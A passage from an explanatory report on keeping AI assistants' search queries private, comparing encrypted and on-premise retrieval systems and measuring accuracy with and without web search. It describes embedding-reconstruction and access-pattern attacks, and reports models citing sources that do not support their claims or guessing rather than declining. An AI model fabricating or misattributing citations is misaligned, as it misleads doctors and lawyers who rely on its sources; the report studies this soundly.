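| Whether a film review is positive | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| The author of a message, out of 50 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The noisy code hides the wording and the author much better than an ordinary embedding does, though the attacker still reconstructed the meaning of one text in four. The code hardly hides the topic. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because queries on different topics have to retrieve different documents. The publisher will therefore probably learn that the doctor is asking about HIV drugs and steroids.

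### Is a large ε acceptable?

Hua and colleagues give two reasons for accepting a large ε. First, other organisations also accept one, including the US Census Bureau, which used 19.61 for the 2020 census. Second, earlier research found that a large ε can still prevent an attacker from reconstructing data, because the formal limit describes the worst case and real attacks do much less damage.

The census comparison is weak. The bureau's ε of 19.61 covered a whole release of population data, whereas 64 applies to a single search and to the smallest difference between two codes. Because ε is an exponent, the limit at 64 is also about 19 quintillion times higher than at 19.61.

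The argument about reconstruction is stronger, and the test results support it. An attacker with no idea what the user asked has to choose among an enormous number of sentences, and a noisy code may not contain enough information to pick the right one. But the publisher of a drug reference could, as with RemoteRAG, compare what it receives with a list of likely questions. Recognising a query on a list is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, and Hua and colleagues didn't test this attack.

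A rough calculation from their noise formula suggests that it would often succeed. At ε = 64, the noise flips about one bit in ten, or around 27 of the 256, when the original bits are clear-cut. If the codes for the ritonavir and cobicistat queries differ in four bits, a publisher that had narrowed the question down to those two would guess correctly about 97% of the time. Codes with less clear-cut bits would protect her somewhat better. Encrypting the embedding doesn't prevent this, because the publisher uses only the noisy code.

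This suggests treating the system as strong protection for the choice of documents, moderate protection for unusual wording, and little protection for a question the publisher could have guessed. That may be enough for a lawyer with a complicated set of facts, but not for a bank whose only secret is the name Fabrikam.

If a collection is small enough for the shortlist to include every passage, the user doesn't need to send a code, and the publisher learns nothing about the topic except which collection the user chose. In Hua and colleagues' tests at 100 megabits per second, scoring 10,000 candidates took 3.9 seconds and 44 MB of data transfer, and scoring 50,000 took 19 seconds and 218 MB. A specialist guide to drug interactions might well be small enough for this.

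### The systems compared

The figures below come from each system's own tests, on different hardware and mostly on different collections, so the times don't show which system is fastest. All the systems are designed for honest-but-curious servers.

| System | What the provider learns about the query | Further trust needed | Collection tested | Time per search | Data per search | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
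| PIR-RAG | Nothing | None | 5,000 documents | 16.8 s | Up to 474 MB | 0.80, against 0.90 for a private graph search |
| PACMANN, text | Nothing | None | 3.2 million documents | 1.1 s | 62 MB, after a 2.7 GB setup | About 90% of ordinary search |
| PACMANN, images | Nothing | None | 100 million vectors | 3.0 s | 414 MB, after a 59.6 GB setup | About 90% of ordinary search |
| Amora | Nothing | None | 8.8 million passages | 1.8 s | 7.5 MB, after a smaller setup | Slightly better than PACMANN |
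| P²RAG | Nothing | Two separate servers and a dealer | 1 million documents | 6.9 s, plus 7.2 s between cities | 17 MB, plus 336 MB between servers | Same results as ordinary search |
| Hua and colleagues | Approximate topic, sometimes more | None | 2.68 million passages | 0.38 s added to an answer | 9.4 MB | 99.4% of ordinary search |

The PACMANN times come from a single processor thread, and Amora's from an eight-core desktop processor. P²RAG ran on 96 threads, and Hua and colleagues used 128 threads and two graphics chips. The PACMANN and Amora times exclude data transfer. Both systems return only the positions of the best passages, so an assistant would still have to fetch the text privately.

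Hua and colleagues also ran some of the systems on the same machine, with the same embeddings and a one-gigabit-per-second connection. On a million passages, their own system took 0.35 seconds, P²RAG 5.0 seconds and RemoteRAG 7.2 seconds. On about 26,000 passages, their system took 0.11 seconds and P²RAG 0.16 seconds. The gap was much smaller because P²RAG's work grows with the size of the collection. P²RAG had some advantages in this test, since it used more processor threads and the timings left out the dealer's preparation.

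RemoteRAG was much slower here than in its own tests, where a search took 0.67 seconds. Hua and colleagues used their own version of it, and with their embeddings it needed a shortlist of about 2,200 documents instead of 160. Two other systems that protect both the query and the publisher's documents, PANTHER and Pisces, took 8 and 17 seconds on the smallest collection. On a million passages, PANTHER ran out of memory on a machine with 256 GB, and Pisces hadn't finished its first search after 27 minutes.

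## Keeping the index under the organisation's own control

Every method so far sends something to an outside search provider for each question, even if the provider can't read it. An organisation with its own copy of the documents can search them without contacting anyone. If the hospital runs an on-premise index, which it stores and searches on its own machines, the doctor's query about ritonavir stays inside the hospital. The search needs no decoys, noise or cryptography, and the assistant can search 50 times for one patient without giving an outsider any more clues.

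In exchange, the hospital has to obtain the documents legally, keep them up to date and guard them. It can search only the documents it has collected.

### Building an index of medical abstracts

Suppose the hospital wants to search the roughly 40 million records in PubMed, treating each as one abstract.

1. It downloads them. The US National Library of Medicine publishes PubMed's records as a full set each year, with daily updates. The hospital adds its own prescribing rules.
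2. Software splits long documents into passages. An abstract is short enough to be one passage, but a 5,000-word paper makes about 20 passages of 256 words.
3. An embedding model computes an embedding for each passage.
4. Search software builds a keyword index and an embedding index.
5. Every night, the software adds new abstracts and deletes withdrawn ones.
6. When the doctor asks a question, the software searches both indexes and gives the best passages to a language model. If prompts must not leave the hospital, it has to run this model itself too.

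*HybridResearcher* (2026) describes a research agent that searches 21 million documents in this way. A small second model then compares the shortlisted passages with the query and reorders them.

Embedding the collection is a large job, but the hospital does it only once for each embedding model. In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) embedded 128 queries in about 80 milliseconds on one graphics card. At that rate, 40 million abstracts would take about seven hours, but abstracts are longer than queries, so a few days might be more realistic.

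Storing embeddings for 40 million abstracts takes about 164 GB if each embedding has 1,024 numbers at four bytes each (40,000,000 × 1,024 × 4). Rounding each number to one byte cuts the total to about 41 GB.

Product quantization compresses embeddings further. The software divides each one into small groups of numbers and replaces each group with a one-byte reference to the most similar group in a shared list. With 256 groups, an embedding takes 256 bytes.

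| How the index stores an embedding | Bytes per abstract | 40 million abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Four bytes per number | 4,096 | 164 GB |
| One byte per number | 1,024 | 41 GB |
| 256 one-byte references | 256 | 10 GB |

The text adds about 60 GB if an abstract averages 1.5 KB, so everything fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. Full papers would need about 20 times as much space. Storing a single embedding per document, made from its title and a summary, saves space. *LiteResearcher* (2026) does this for 32 million web pages, and estimates that indexing every passage would make the index about ten times larger. But a summary of a long review might not mention triamcinolone, and the embedding search could then miss the table the doctor needs.

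### What it costs

Searching an index of this size takes very little hardware. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) kept 20 million embeddings on a solid-state drive instead of in memory. One virtual processor with 4 GB of memory answered 70 searches a second, each in about 12 milliseconds, for less than a dollar per 8 million searches. Renting this cloud capacity costs about three cents an hour, or under $300 a year. Twice the capacity would hold 40 million embeddings of the same size.

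A local language model costs much more. Gemma 4 31B, a medium-sized open model, has 31 billion parameters, which take up 62 GB at two bytes each, so it needs at least one large graphics card.

For a rough budget, suppose the hospital's equipment costs as much to run as the 48-core server in Tremblay Thibault and colleagues' tests, which rents for $7.20 an hour, or $63,000 a year. Suppose maintenance also takes a quarter of an engineer's time, at $50,000 a year. A hospital that made 10,000 searches a day would then pay about 3 cents per search, while a clinic that made 500 would pay about 62 cents. Several clinics could share an index to reduce the cost, but whoever ran it would see all their queries.

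The hospital may also have to accept a weaker model. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, gave three models the same local keyword index of 553 million documents. GPT-6.1 Sol is available only from OpenAI, but an organisation can run the other two on its own machines. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Type of question | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
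|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (80 questions) | 85.0% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Totals and other calculations (68) | 94.1% | 66.2% | 57.4% |
| Complete lists (71) | 90.1% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Facts from linked documents (204) | 94.6% | 65.7% | 70.1% |

The index was good enough for a strong model, but smaller models used it poorly. Larger open models would probably do better, though they need more graphics cards. A hospital that trusts its model provider could instead keep only the index on site and send the retrieved passages to a stronger hosted model. The search would stay private, but the model provider would see the conversation.

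### Local copies compared with live search

Organisations that want more than medical abstracts can download much of the public web. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) released CompactDS, a collection of 639 million documents that includes web pages, textbooks, academic papers and forum posts. They divided it into 1.9 billion passages, whose embeddings would take more than 5 TB uncompressed. Product quantization reduced this to 456 GB, which fits in the memory of one large server. The server uses the compressed embeddings to find up to 1,000 candidate passages, then ranks them with more accurate embeddings.

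An earlier collection, MassiveDS, needed more than 12 TB of memory to avoid waits of several minutes. CompactDS uses 4% as much memory and scored slightly higher on the test used to compare them. Lyu and colleagues credit its varied, high-quality sources and the two-stage search. A 125 GB version of CompactDS lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues also compared CompactDS with Google Search on exam questions in subjects such as science, law and medicine. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, average accuracy was 55.1% using CompactDS and 51.3% using Google. With QwQ 32B, a stronger model, accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 63.1% using either one, and accuracy in mathematics was slightly higher using Google (94.0%) than CompactDS (93.2%).

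The comparison favoured the local collection in some ways. Exam answers rarely change, so Google's newer pages were little help, and many of the pages Google found wouldn't load automatically. Lyu and colleagues also filtered Google's results more strictly than their own collection, to stop the model from finding the test questions online. That filter doesn't explain the whole gap, because on one of the harder tests Google scored 46.4% even without it, compared with 53.1% for CompactDS.

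In *MM-DeepResearch* (2026), which tested an agent on questions that involve images, searching the live web consistently beat searching an offline collection because the web was larger and more current. The offline results were still competitive, at 63.4% and 62.7% on two tests. Local search is also faster. *LiteResearcher*'s index returned results in about 0.15 seconds, roughly a tenth of the time an online search took.

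The search method matters as well as the collection. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed set of 100,195 documents. Switching from keyword search to a good embedding model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and slightly reduced the number of searches it made. But the researchers had collected the documents specifically for these questions, so the test doesn't show how often a general collection would contain the answer.

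Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues came closer to testing that. They took the deliberately obscure questions in BrowseComp-Plus and looked for evidence in ClimbMix, a collection that NVIDIA had assembled for training language models. ClimbMix has 553 million documents and a 559 GB keyword index, but it fully supported only 80 of the questions, fewer than a tenth, and the researchers had to edit 43 of those. Some of the other questions failed their checks for reasons such as an ambiguous answer.

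A specialist collection has the opposite problem, since it may cover its own field well and little else. PubMed alone raised Llama's average on the exams by only 0.1 percentage points, while all of CompactDS raised it by 6.8. But PubMed may be enough for the doctor. The title of the 2014 case report contains both "ritonavir" and "triamcinolone", so even a simple keyword search would find it.

None of these tests used a hospital's or law firm's own questions. Before buying anything, a hospital could take a few hundred questions that its pharmacists answered last year and count how many of the answers appear in the proposed index.

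### Updates, licences and questions the index can't answer

A local copy starts to go out of date as soon as the download finishes. *HybridResearcher*, from October 2026, combines a Wikipedia copy from June 2026 with web pages from a mid-2025 crawl. CompactDS's copies of Wikipedia date from 2018 and 2023. Old pages do little harm when the question is about a long-known drug interaction, but they could be dangerous if a regulator withdrew the drug last week. A monthly copy of the web is almost useless to a bank that needs today's news about Fabrikam.

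Frequent updates needn't expose anyone's questions if the hospital downloads the same material on a fixed schedule. If it fetches every new PubMed record at 2 a.m., the library learns that the hospital keeps a copy, but not what its doctors ask. If PubMed adds 1.5 million abstracts a year, each night's download contains about 4,000, or roughly 6 MB of text. The schedule and the selection must not depend on current patients, because a hospital that downloaded only HIV papers, or ran an extra update whenever a difficult case arrived, would give the library clues about those patients.

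The assistant could also search the local index first and use live search only when that fails. This would hide most queries, but those sent to live search would tend to be about rare diseases, new drugs and recent events, which are often the most revealing. The hospital could ask the doctor to approve each of these searches, since there would be far fewer of them.

Licences are harder to work around. A subscription to a clinical reference such as UpToDate typically lets doctors read the articles but doesn't let the hospital copy and index the whole collection. The hospital can negotiate for a copy, rely on open sources, or query the publisher's server privately if the publisher supports one of the encrypted methods described earlier. Even downloadable public collections of web pages contain copyrighted text, so a law firm should check the terms before building a commercial service on one.

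### An encrypted index on rented servers

An organisation that doesn't want to run its own machines can store an encrypted index with a cloud company and keep the key. The server also needs something it can search, so encrypting only the documents isn't enough. If the organisation uploaded ordinary embeddings, the cloud company could use the vec2text attack to try to reconstruct the text. When Ye and colleagues tested this attack, it scored 83 out of 100 for matching the original wording.

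Encrypting the embeddings as well does not hide the access pattern, meaning which stored items the server reads for each search. Rathee and colleagues describe an attack on encrypted keyword search that recovered about 85% of queries using only access patterns and about ten queries the attacker already knew.

Zhu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Compass*, hide the access pattern with oblivious RAM (ORAM), a way of storing data that changes an item's location every time someone reads it. The server keeps encrypted blocks in a branching tree, and the user's computer keeps a private list of which path through the tree leads to each block. A read works as follows:

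1. The user's computer looks up the block it needs, which is somewhere on path 3, and downloads everything on that path.
2. It decrypts the path and finds the block.
3. It assigns the block to a new random path, such as path 6.
4. It encrypts everything again and writes as much as it can back to path 3. It holds any blocks that don't fit there until a later write.

If the computer needs the same block tomorrow, it will request path 6. To the server, the two requests look like unrelated random choices.

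In Compass, each block holds an embedding and its links to similar ones, and the user's computer follows the links towards the query. A simple version would need thousands of exchanges with the server. Zhu and colleagues reduced this to 16 for a collection of 8.8 million passages, partly by keeping a compressed copy of the embeddings on the user's computer to help choose which links to follow. The results were as accurate as those of an ordinary search, and the user's computer can detect whether the server has altered them. The server learns only when searches happen, how many there are and roughly how much data the user stores.

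The drawback is the amount of data transferred, which was 562 MB for each search of the 8.8 million passages. A question that took five searches would use 2.8 GB. A collection of 1.5 million passages from a health search engine still needed 380 MB per search. Searches took around a second on a fast connection, but searching the larger collection over a slow connection between distant regions took about 13 seconds. Zhu and colleagues also designed Compass for people searching their own files, so a hospital would need a gateway to manage the private list for all its doctors.

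Newer systems are more efficient than Compass. In *BiSON*, Das, Ravi and colleagues (2026) redesigned the ORAM storage and report up to 28 times less data and up to 23.5 times less delay than Compass, with collections of a billion items. In Onyx, Rathee and colleagues put the ORAM software inside a secure enclave next to the storage, so that the large transfers stay within the data centre. They estimate that Compass handles about 100 searches per dollar, compared with over 8 million for Onyx. But Onyx relies on the enclave being secure, and their threat model excludes physical attacks, such as those that broke Intel and AMD enclaves in 2025.

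### Splitting the index between two cloud companies

Hua and Xiao (2026), in *SPRUCE*, rely on two cloud companies that don't share their records. Like P²RAG, their system splits each number into two random-looking parts and gives one to each company. P²RAG then has to score every full embedding, while SPRUCE starts with a much shorter code:

1. The hospital's software turns each document into a code of 128 bits and an ordinary embedding, and splits both between the companies. It also gives each company a copy of the encrypted text.
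2. The doctor's computer turns the query into a code and splits it in the same way. Working together, the servers count the bits that differ between the query's code and every document's, without either server seeing the codes.
3. The servers learn which documents fall within a fixed distance of the query and send their parts of those documents' embeddings to the doctor's computer.
4. Her computer puts the embeddings back together, chooses the best documents and fetches their encrypted text through PIR.

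The search kept 95% to 98% of the quality of an ordinary search. For 5.4 million documents, it took 3.0 seconds with a 10-gigabit connection between the companies, and about 40 seconds at 100 megabits. Searching only the most promising fifth of the index cut these times to 1.1 and 8.6 seconds, with a small loss of quality.

In a full search, the server operators can see which documents made the shortlist, though only as positions in a shuffled list. If a doctor repeats a question, the operators see the same shortlist again. Over time, they can also work out which documents are similar. Hua and Xiao tried to guess each document's ten nearest neighbours from the shortlists. They were right 2% to 7% of the time in an ordinary test, and 10% to 28% after 20,000 queries covering much more of the collection. Someone who learned the subject of one document could infer the subject of others, though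 the shortlists don't reveal what the documents say.

### Cheaper encryption that reveals more

Ye and colleagues' system, ppRAG, encrypts embeddings in a way that lets a single server compare the distances between them directly. The user's software multiplies each embedding by a secret number and adds noise.

With Ye and colleagues' settings, the secret number is 3, and the noise changes any distance between a query and a document by at most 0.3. Suppose one document is 0.5 away from the query and another is 0.8 away. After encryption, the nearer one is at most 3 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 away and the other is at least 3 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.1 away, so the server still ranks them correctly. It could misrank two documents only if their original distances differed by less than 0.2.

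Encrypting an embedding takes about a tenth of a millisecond, but the protection is weak. Embeddings usually have length 1, so the encrypted ones would all have a length close to 3. The cloud company could use that to work out the secret multiplier and divide by it, recovering the original embedding with an error of no more than 0.075. In Ye and colleagues' tests, encryption cut the vec2text attack's score from 83 to 12, but the attack still recovered about half of the original words, which could include a drug name such as "ritonavir". An attack designed for noisy embeddings might recover more. The cloud company can also see which documents its server returns.

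*MESS* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the server short codes with randomly flipped bits instead. The noise makes a search miss many good results. With a single index, a search of a standard image collection found only 57% of the right items, even after returning 1,500 candidates. MESS therefore searches several differently coded indexes and combines the results. It is up to 15 times faster than Compass, but it only limits what the server can infer from the codes, whereas ORAM hides the access pattern.

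*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both documents and queries under homomorphic encryption on one server. It retrieved only 72% to 74% of the right passages from a collection of 100,000. *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-Scale Datasets* (Saeki, Kawahara and Aman, 2026) combines homomorphic encryption with an enclave. Its system handled more than 50 searches a second on collections of about a million items and returned over 90% of the right results.

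The figures below come from different machines and collections.

| System | What has to hold | What the cloud company can still learn | Largest collection in the figures | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Encryption | Timing, number of searches, amount of data | 8.8 million passages | About 1 s, or 13 s on a slow connection |
| Onyx | Encryption and the enclave | Timing and number of searches | 20 million embeddings | 0.012 s |
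| SPRUCE | Two companies stay separate | Which unnamed documents each search shortlists | 5.4 million documents | 3.0 s, or 1.1 s for a partial search |
| ppRAG | Noise defeats reconstruction | Approximate embeddings, documents returned | 100,000 embeddings | Not measured end to end |
| MESS | Noise defeats reconstruction | Noisy codes, candidates returned | 100 million image embeddings | 0.05 s |
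| PRAG | Encryption | Some traces of the search path | 100,000 items | 1.3 s or 7.9 s |

Compass or one of its faster successors best protects a hospital's patient notes from the cloud company. For public abstracts, only the queries need hiding, so a small machine in the hospital's own server room is simpler and probably cheaper.

### Who can still look inside

Keeping the index in the building doesn't hide a doctor's searches from her colleagues. The hospital's system administrators can usually read the query log, and a curious one could find out which drugs a doctor looked up just after a well-known patient arrived. The hospital can delete logs quickly, restrict who may open them and record each time someone does. But it also needs some record of what the assistant found, in case a wrong answer harms a patient.

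An index also makes a break-in more damaging, because an intruder who copies it gets patient notes, staff emails and legal files that may previously have been in separate systems. Stealing only the embeddings would be almost as useful, since the intruder could run the same reconstruction attack as Ye and colleagues. Keeping public documents in a separate index limits the damage. With PubMed, for example, only the log of who searched it is secret.

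The assistant can also show a document to the wrong employee. Suppose the bank indexes all its files, including the deal team's plan to buy Fabrikam. A trader asks, "What's new with Fabrikam?", and the assistant finds the plan and summarises it. The trader didn't break into anything, and may not have known the plan existed.

To prevent this, the index must store each document's access permissions with every passage, and the search software must check them before it passes anything to the model. Telling the model to keep the plan secret is much less reliable, because by then the model has already read it. The permissions also have to stay current. If the bank removes someone from the deal team in the morning but the index copies permissions only at night, that person can still get answers about Fabrikam for the rest of the day.

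Encrypting the index doesn't solve this problem. SPRUCE and ppRAG both assume the user's computer is trustworthy, so if every employee's computer has the same key, the trader can still read the index even though the cloud company can't. Compass gives each user a separate index, and one user can't search another's even with the cloud company's help. That works well for private files, but a deal team that shares documents would need its own index and key, and a new key whenever someone left.

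## How much accuracy is lost without retrieval

The simplest way to keep queries from a search provider is to turn off web search and let the model answer from its training alone. To measure how much accuracy is lost, researchers need to give the same model the same test with and without search. Comparing different models or different tests can produce a large gap that has little to do with search.

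### Law, medicine, research and programming

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracy with and without retrieval in subjects where mistakes can have serious consequences. The test has 950 conversations: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Each starts with a prepared question, such as whether a court should admit a witness's account of what the defendant had said about his travel plans. Another AI model then writes two follow-up questions. The model being tested answers all three questions and is instructed to cite a source for every factual claim.

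To save money, Fan and colleagues scored 500 of the conversations, including all those on programming. In the other subjects, they took up to five claims from each answer and had an automatic judge check them:

1. The judge searches the web for the cited source and other evidence, for up to five rounds.
2. It opens the full text of the most promising pages, including PDFs, and picks out the relevant passages.
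3. It decides whether the cited source exists and whether that source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge marked a whole answer as a failure if it tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. The table shows the percentage of claims (or programming answers) that failed.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
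|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate of unsupported claims, removing about two-thirds of them in medicine but only about a quarter in law. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law with search than without. Its legal score depended more on how long it reasoned before answering than on search. Without search, 46.4% of its legal claims were unsupported when it didn't reason at all, and 25.7% when it reasoned the most. Some of the legal questions come from bar exams, which test settled rules that many textbooks repeat, so a model may gain less from looking them up.

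The 86% medical failure rate for Opus 4.5 includes true statements with the wrong citation, so the share of false statements may be lower. Without search, a model has to remember both the fact and a document that states it, which models are bad at. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* describes a test in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of its scholarly citations wrong. The table therefore overstates the loss for a doctor who only wants the right answer, but it is a fairer guide for one who wants to check the answer against its source.

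The automatic judge also makes mistakes. For roughly 120 claims about research papers, its verdicts matched those of human checkers 97% of the time on whether the source was real, and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much lower error rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing on, under 1% of claims in each of five subjects, including law and regulation. OpenAI used prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and counted factual errors, while Fan and colleagues wrote difficult questions and also counted bad citations. So the HalluHard percentages don't predict how often an assistant will be wrong in everyday use. The difference between the columns with and without search is more informative.

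### Tests of simpler facts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives older results for the same models with browsing on and off. It uses two public tests that ask for long factual answers. LongFact covers concepts and specific things such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. Another model, o3, listed the claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table gives the error rates with browsing off and on.

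| Test | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on | GPT-5 Thinking, browsing off | GPT-5 Thinking, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, people, places and other things | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

On these tests, GPT-5 Thinking lost less than three percentage points without browsing. On SimpleQA, a test of short questions with a single correct answer, the same model lost about 40 points. It scored 55% without the web, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% with web access. That is close to the highest score possible, because around 3% of the test's questions or answers are faulty.

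The choice of questions explains much of this difference. LongFact's topics are covered extensively on the web, so they appear many times in a model's training data. SimpleQA uses questions selected because GPT-4 had trouble with them.

Two other error rates for GPT-5, 9.6% with browsing and 47% without, can't show how much browsing contributes, because they come from different questions and count different things. Both are for gpt-5-main, the faster version of the model. The 9.6% is the share of claims that OpenAI found to be incorrect in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT users, who often ask easy things. The 47% is the share of SimpleQA questions that the model got wrong. People often compare the two figures and wrongly conclude that search removes four-fifths of the model's errors.

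It would be just as wrong to subtract the scores in Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google. One test measures recall without search and another measures answers with search, but the search questions are harder and often need several facts in a row. The scores are still useful for comparing models within each test:

| Model | Recall test, no search | Search test |
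|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 points higher than GPT-5 mini without search, but only 16 points higher with it. A clinic that runs a small model on its own machines would therefore probably lose more accuracy by turning search off than a customer of the largest hosted models would. This is consistent with the earlier example of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that lost 15 to 45 points without retrieval.

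### What a model can't remember

No amount of training helps with something that happened after the training ended. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, sorted one set of difficult questions by the year in which the answer last changed. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Year the answer last changed | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
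| Before 2024 | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| 2025 | 0.0% | 7.1% |

Search made almost no difference for the oldest facts, but without it the model got none of the newest ones right. Retrieval is also needed for documents that were never public, such as a hospital's own prescribing rules, because a model of any size can't have learned them.

When a model fails to recall an older public fact, it has often still learned that fact. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (August 2026), Calderon and Yona tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it context like that of the original article and seeing whether it could complete the statement. Then they asked for the fact in differently worded questions without that context.

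Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them, and still missed 11% to 12% when they could reason before answering. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but much harder to recall. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't stored.

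The direction of a question matters too. If an article introduces a person and then names her invention, a model finds it harder to start from the invention and name the person. It has no such trouble when it can pick the answer from a list. The doctor's question about her patient may be easier than it looks for this reason, because she names both drugs and asks whether they could explain the symptoms. If she had listed only the symptoms, the model would have had to come up with the interaction itself. (Calderon and Yona didn't test medical cases, so this is a guess from their results.)

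An organisation that does not use search could therefore recover some accuracy by letting the model reason for longer. However, Calderon and Yona studied facts from Wikipedia, which appear often in training data. A model may not have stored a detail that appears in only one case report.

### Models that admit they don't know

What a user loses without search also depends on whether the model guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA without the web:

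| Result | o4-mini | GPT-5 Thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer given | 1% | 52% |

The older model answers slightly more questions correctly, but it is also wrong three times as often. A confident wrong answer to a doctor's question could harm a patient, while "I don't know" means she has to take the time to look the answer up.

Recent models have improved a lot in this respect. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026, tests how well models recall facts from fields including health, law and business. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, declines 36 and gets 4 wrong, its hallucination rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

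The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it answers at most 4 in every 100 questions wrongly. The highest accuracy is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, so even the model with the best recall fails to answer about a third of the questions correctly, though the test leaves out questions that have become too easy.

Fan and colleagues asked several models about little-known artworks and research papers and about fictitious ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item didn't exist. The researchers suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real but obscure item, which is enough to make it guess. Models may therefore be most likely to make up the facts that most need looking up.

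### Whether stronger models need search less

Newer models lose less accuracy without search on well-documented facts. Browsing cut o3's error rate on biographies by 18.5 percentage points but GPT-5 Thinking's by only 2.7, because the newer model made so few errors without it. Recall of short facts has also improved. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports a score of 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5 with search was already close to a perfect score on the original test, so better recall should be narrowing the gap on such questions.

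On harder questions, better models also gain more from search. On Seal-Hard, the set of 254 questions that Pham and colleagues sorted by year, search raised GPT-4.1's score by 5.5 points and GPT-5's by 26. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's recall test and 55% fewer on its search test. A stronger model may therefore lose more accuracy than a weaker one when search is off, even though it can recall more facts.

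Direct comparisons for the newest models are harder to find. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor, but doesn't compare its accuracy with browsing on and off. Based on the late-2026 recall scores, the gap probably remains large for obscure facts, and a stronger model doesn't remove it for last week's news.

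### When search makes the answer worse

Pham and colleagues wrote their questions so that a web search would return conflicting or unhelpful pages. The table shows the percentage of Seal-Hard questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 60.2% |
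| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |

With search, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on facts that never change, and from 24.3% to 9.9% on facts that change slowly. Apparently, bad search results led it to abandon correct answers it would have given without them. GPT-4.1's accuracy also fell slightly on unchanging facts, from 21.5% to 17.7%, but rose on fast-changing ones, from 1.6% to 17.2%.

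The comparison isn't quite fair to DeepSeek-R1. The researchers pasted Google results into its prompt, so it couldn't search again if the results were poor, whereas the GPT models used ChatGPT's own search. GPT-5 may also have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers tested it after publishing the questions and couldn't stop it from finding them online. Still, GPT-5's results suggest that a strong model with a good search tool can handle messy pages much better than the models of early 2025 could. An organisation that connects an older open model to a basic search engine may not get the same benefit.

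A citation can also make a wrong answer look reliable. For the research questions in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues counted separately how often the cited source was wrong or missing and how often the source didn't support the claim:

| Model | Bad source | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
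| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real paper, but about half of its claims weren't supported by what it cited. One cause was that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have filled in details they hadn't read. A lawyer can easily catch an invented case because it won't turn up in a legal database, but it takes longer to catch a real case that doesn't support the argument, since someone has to read it.

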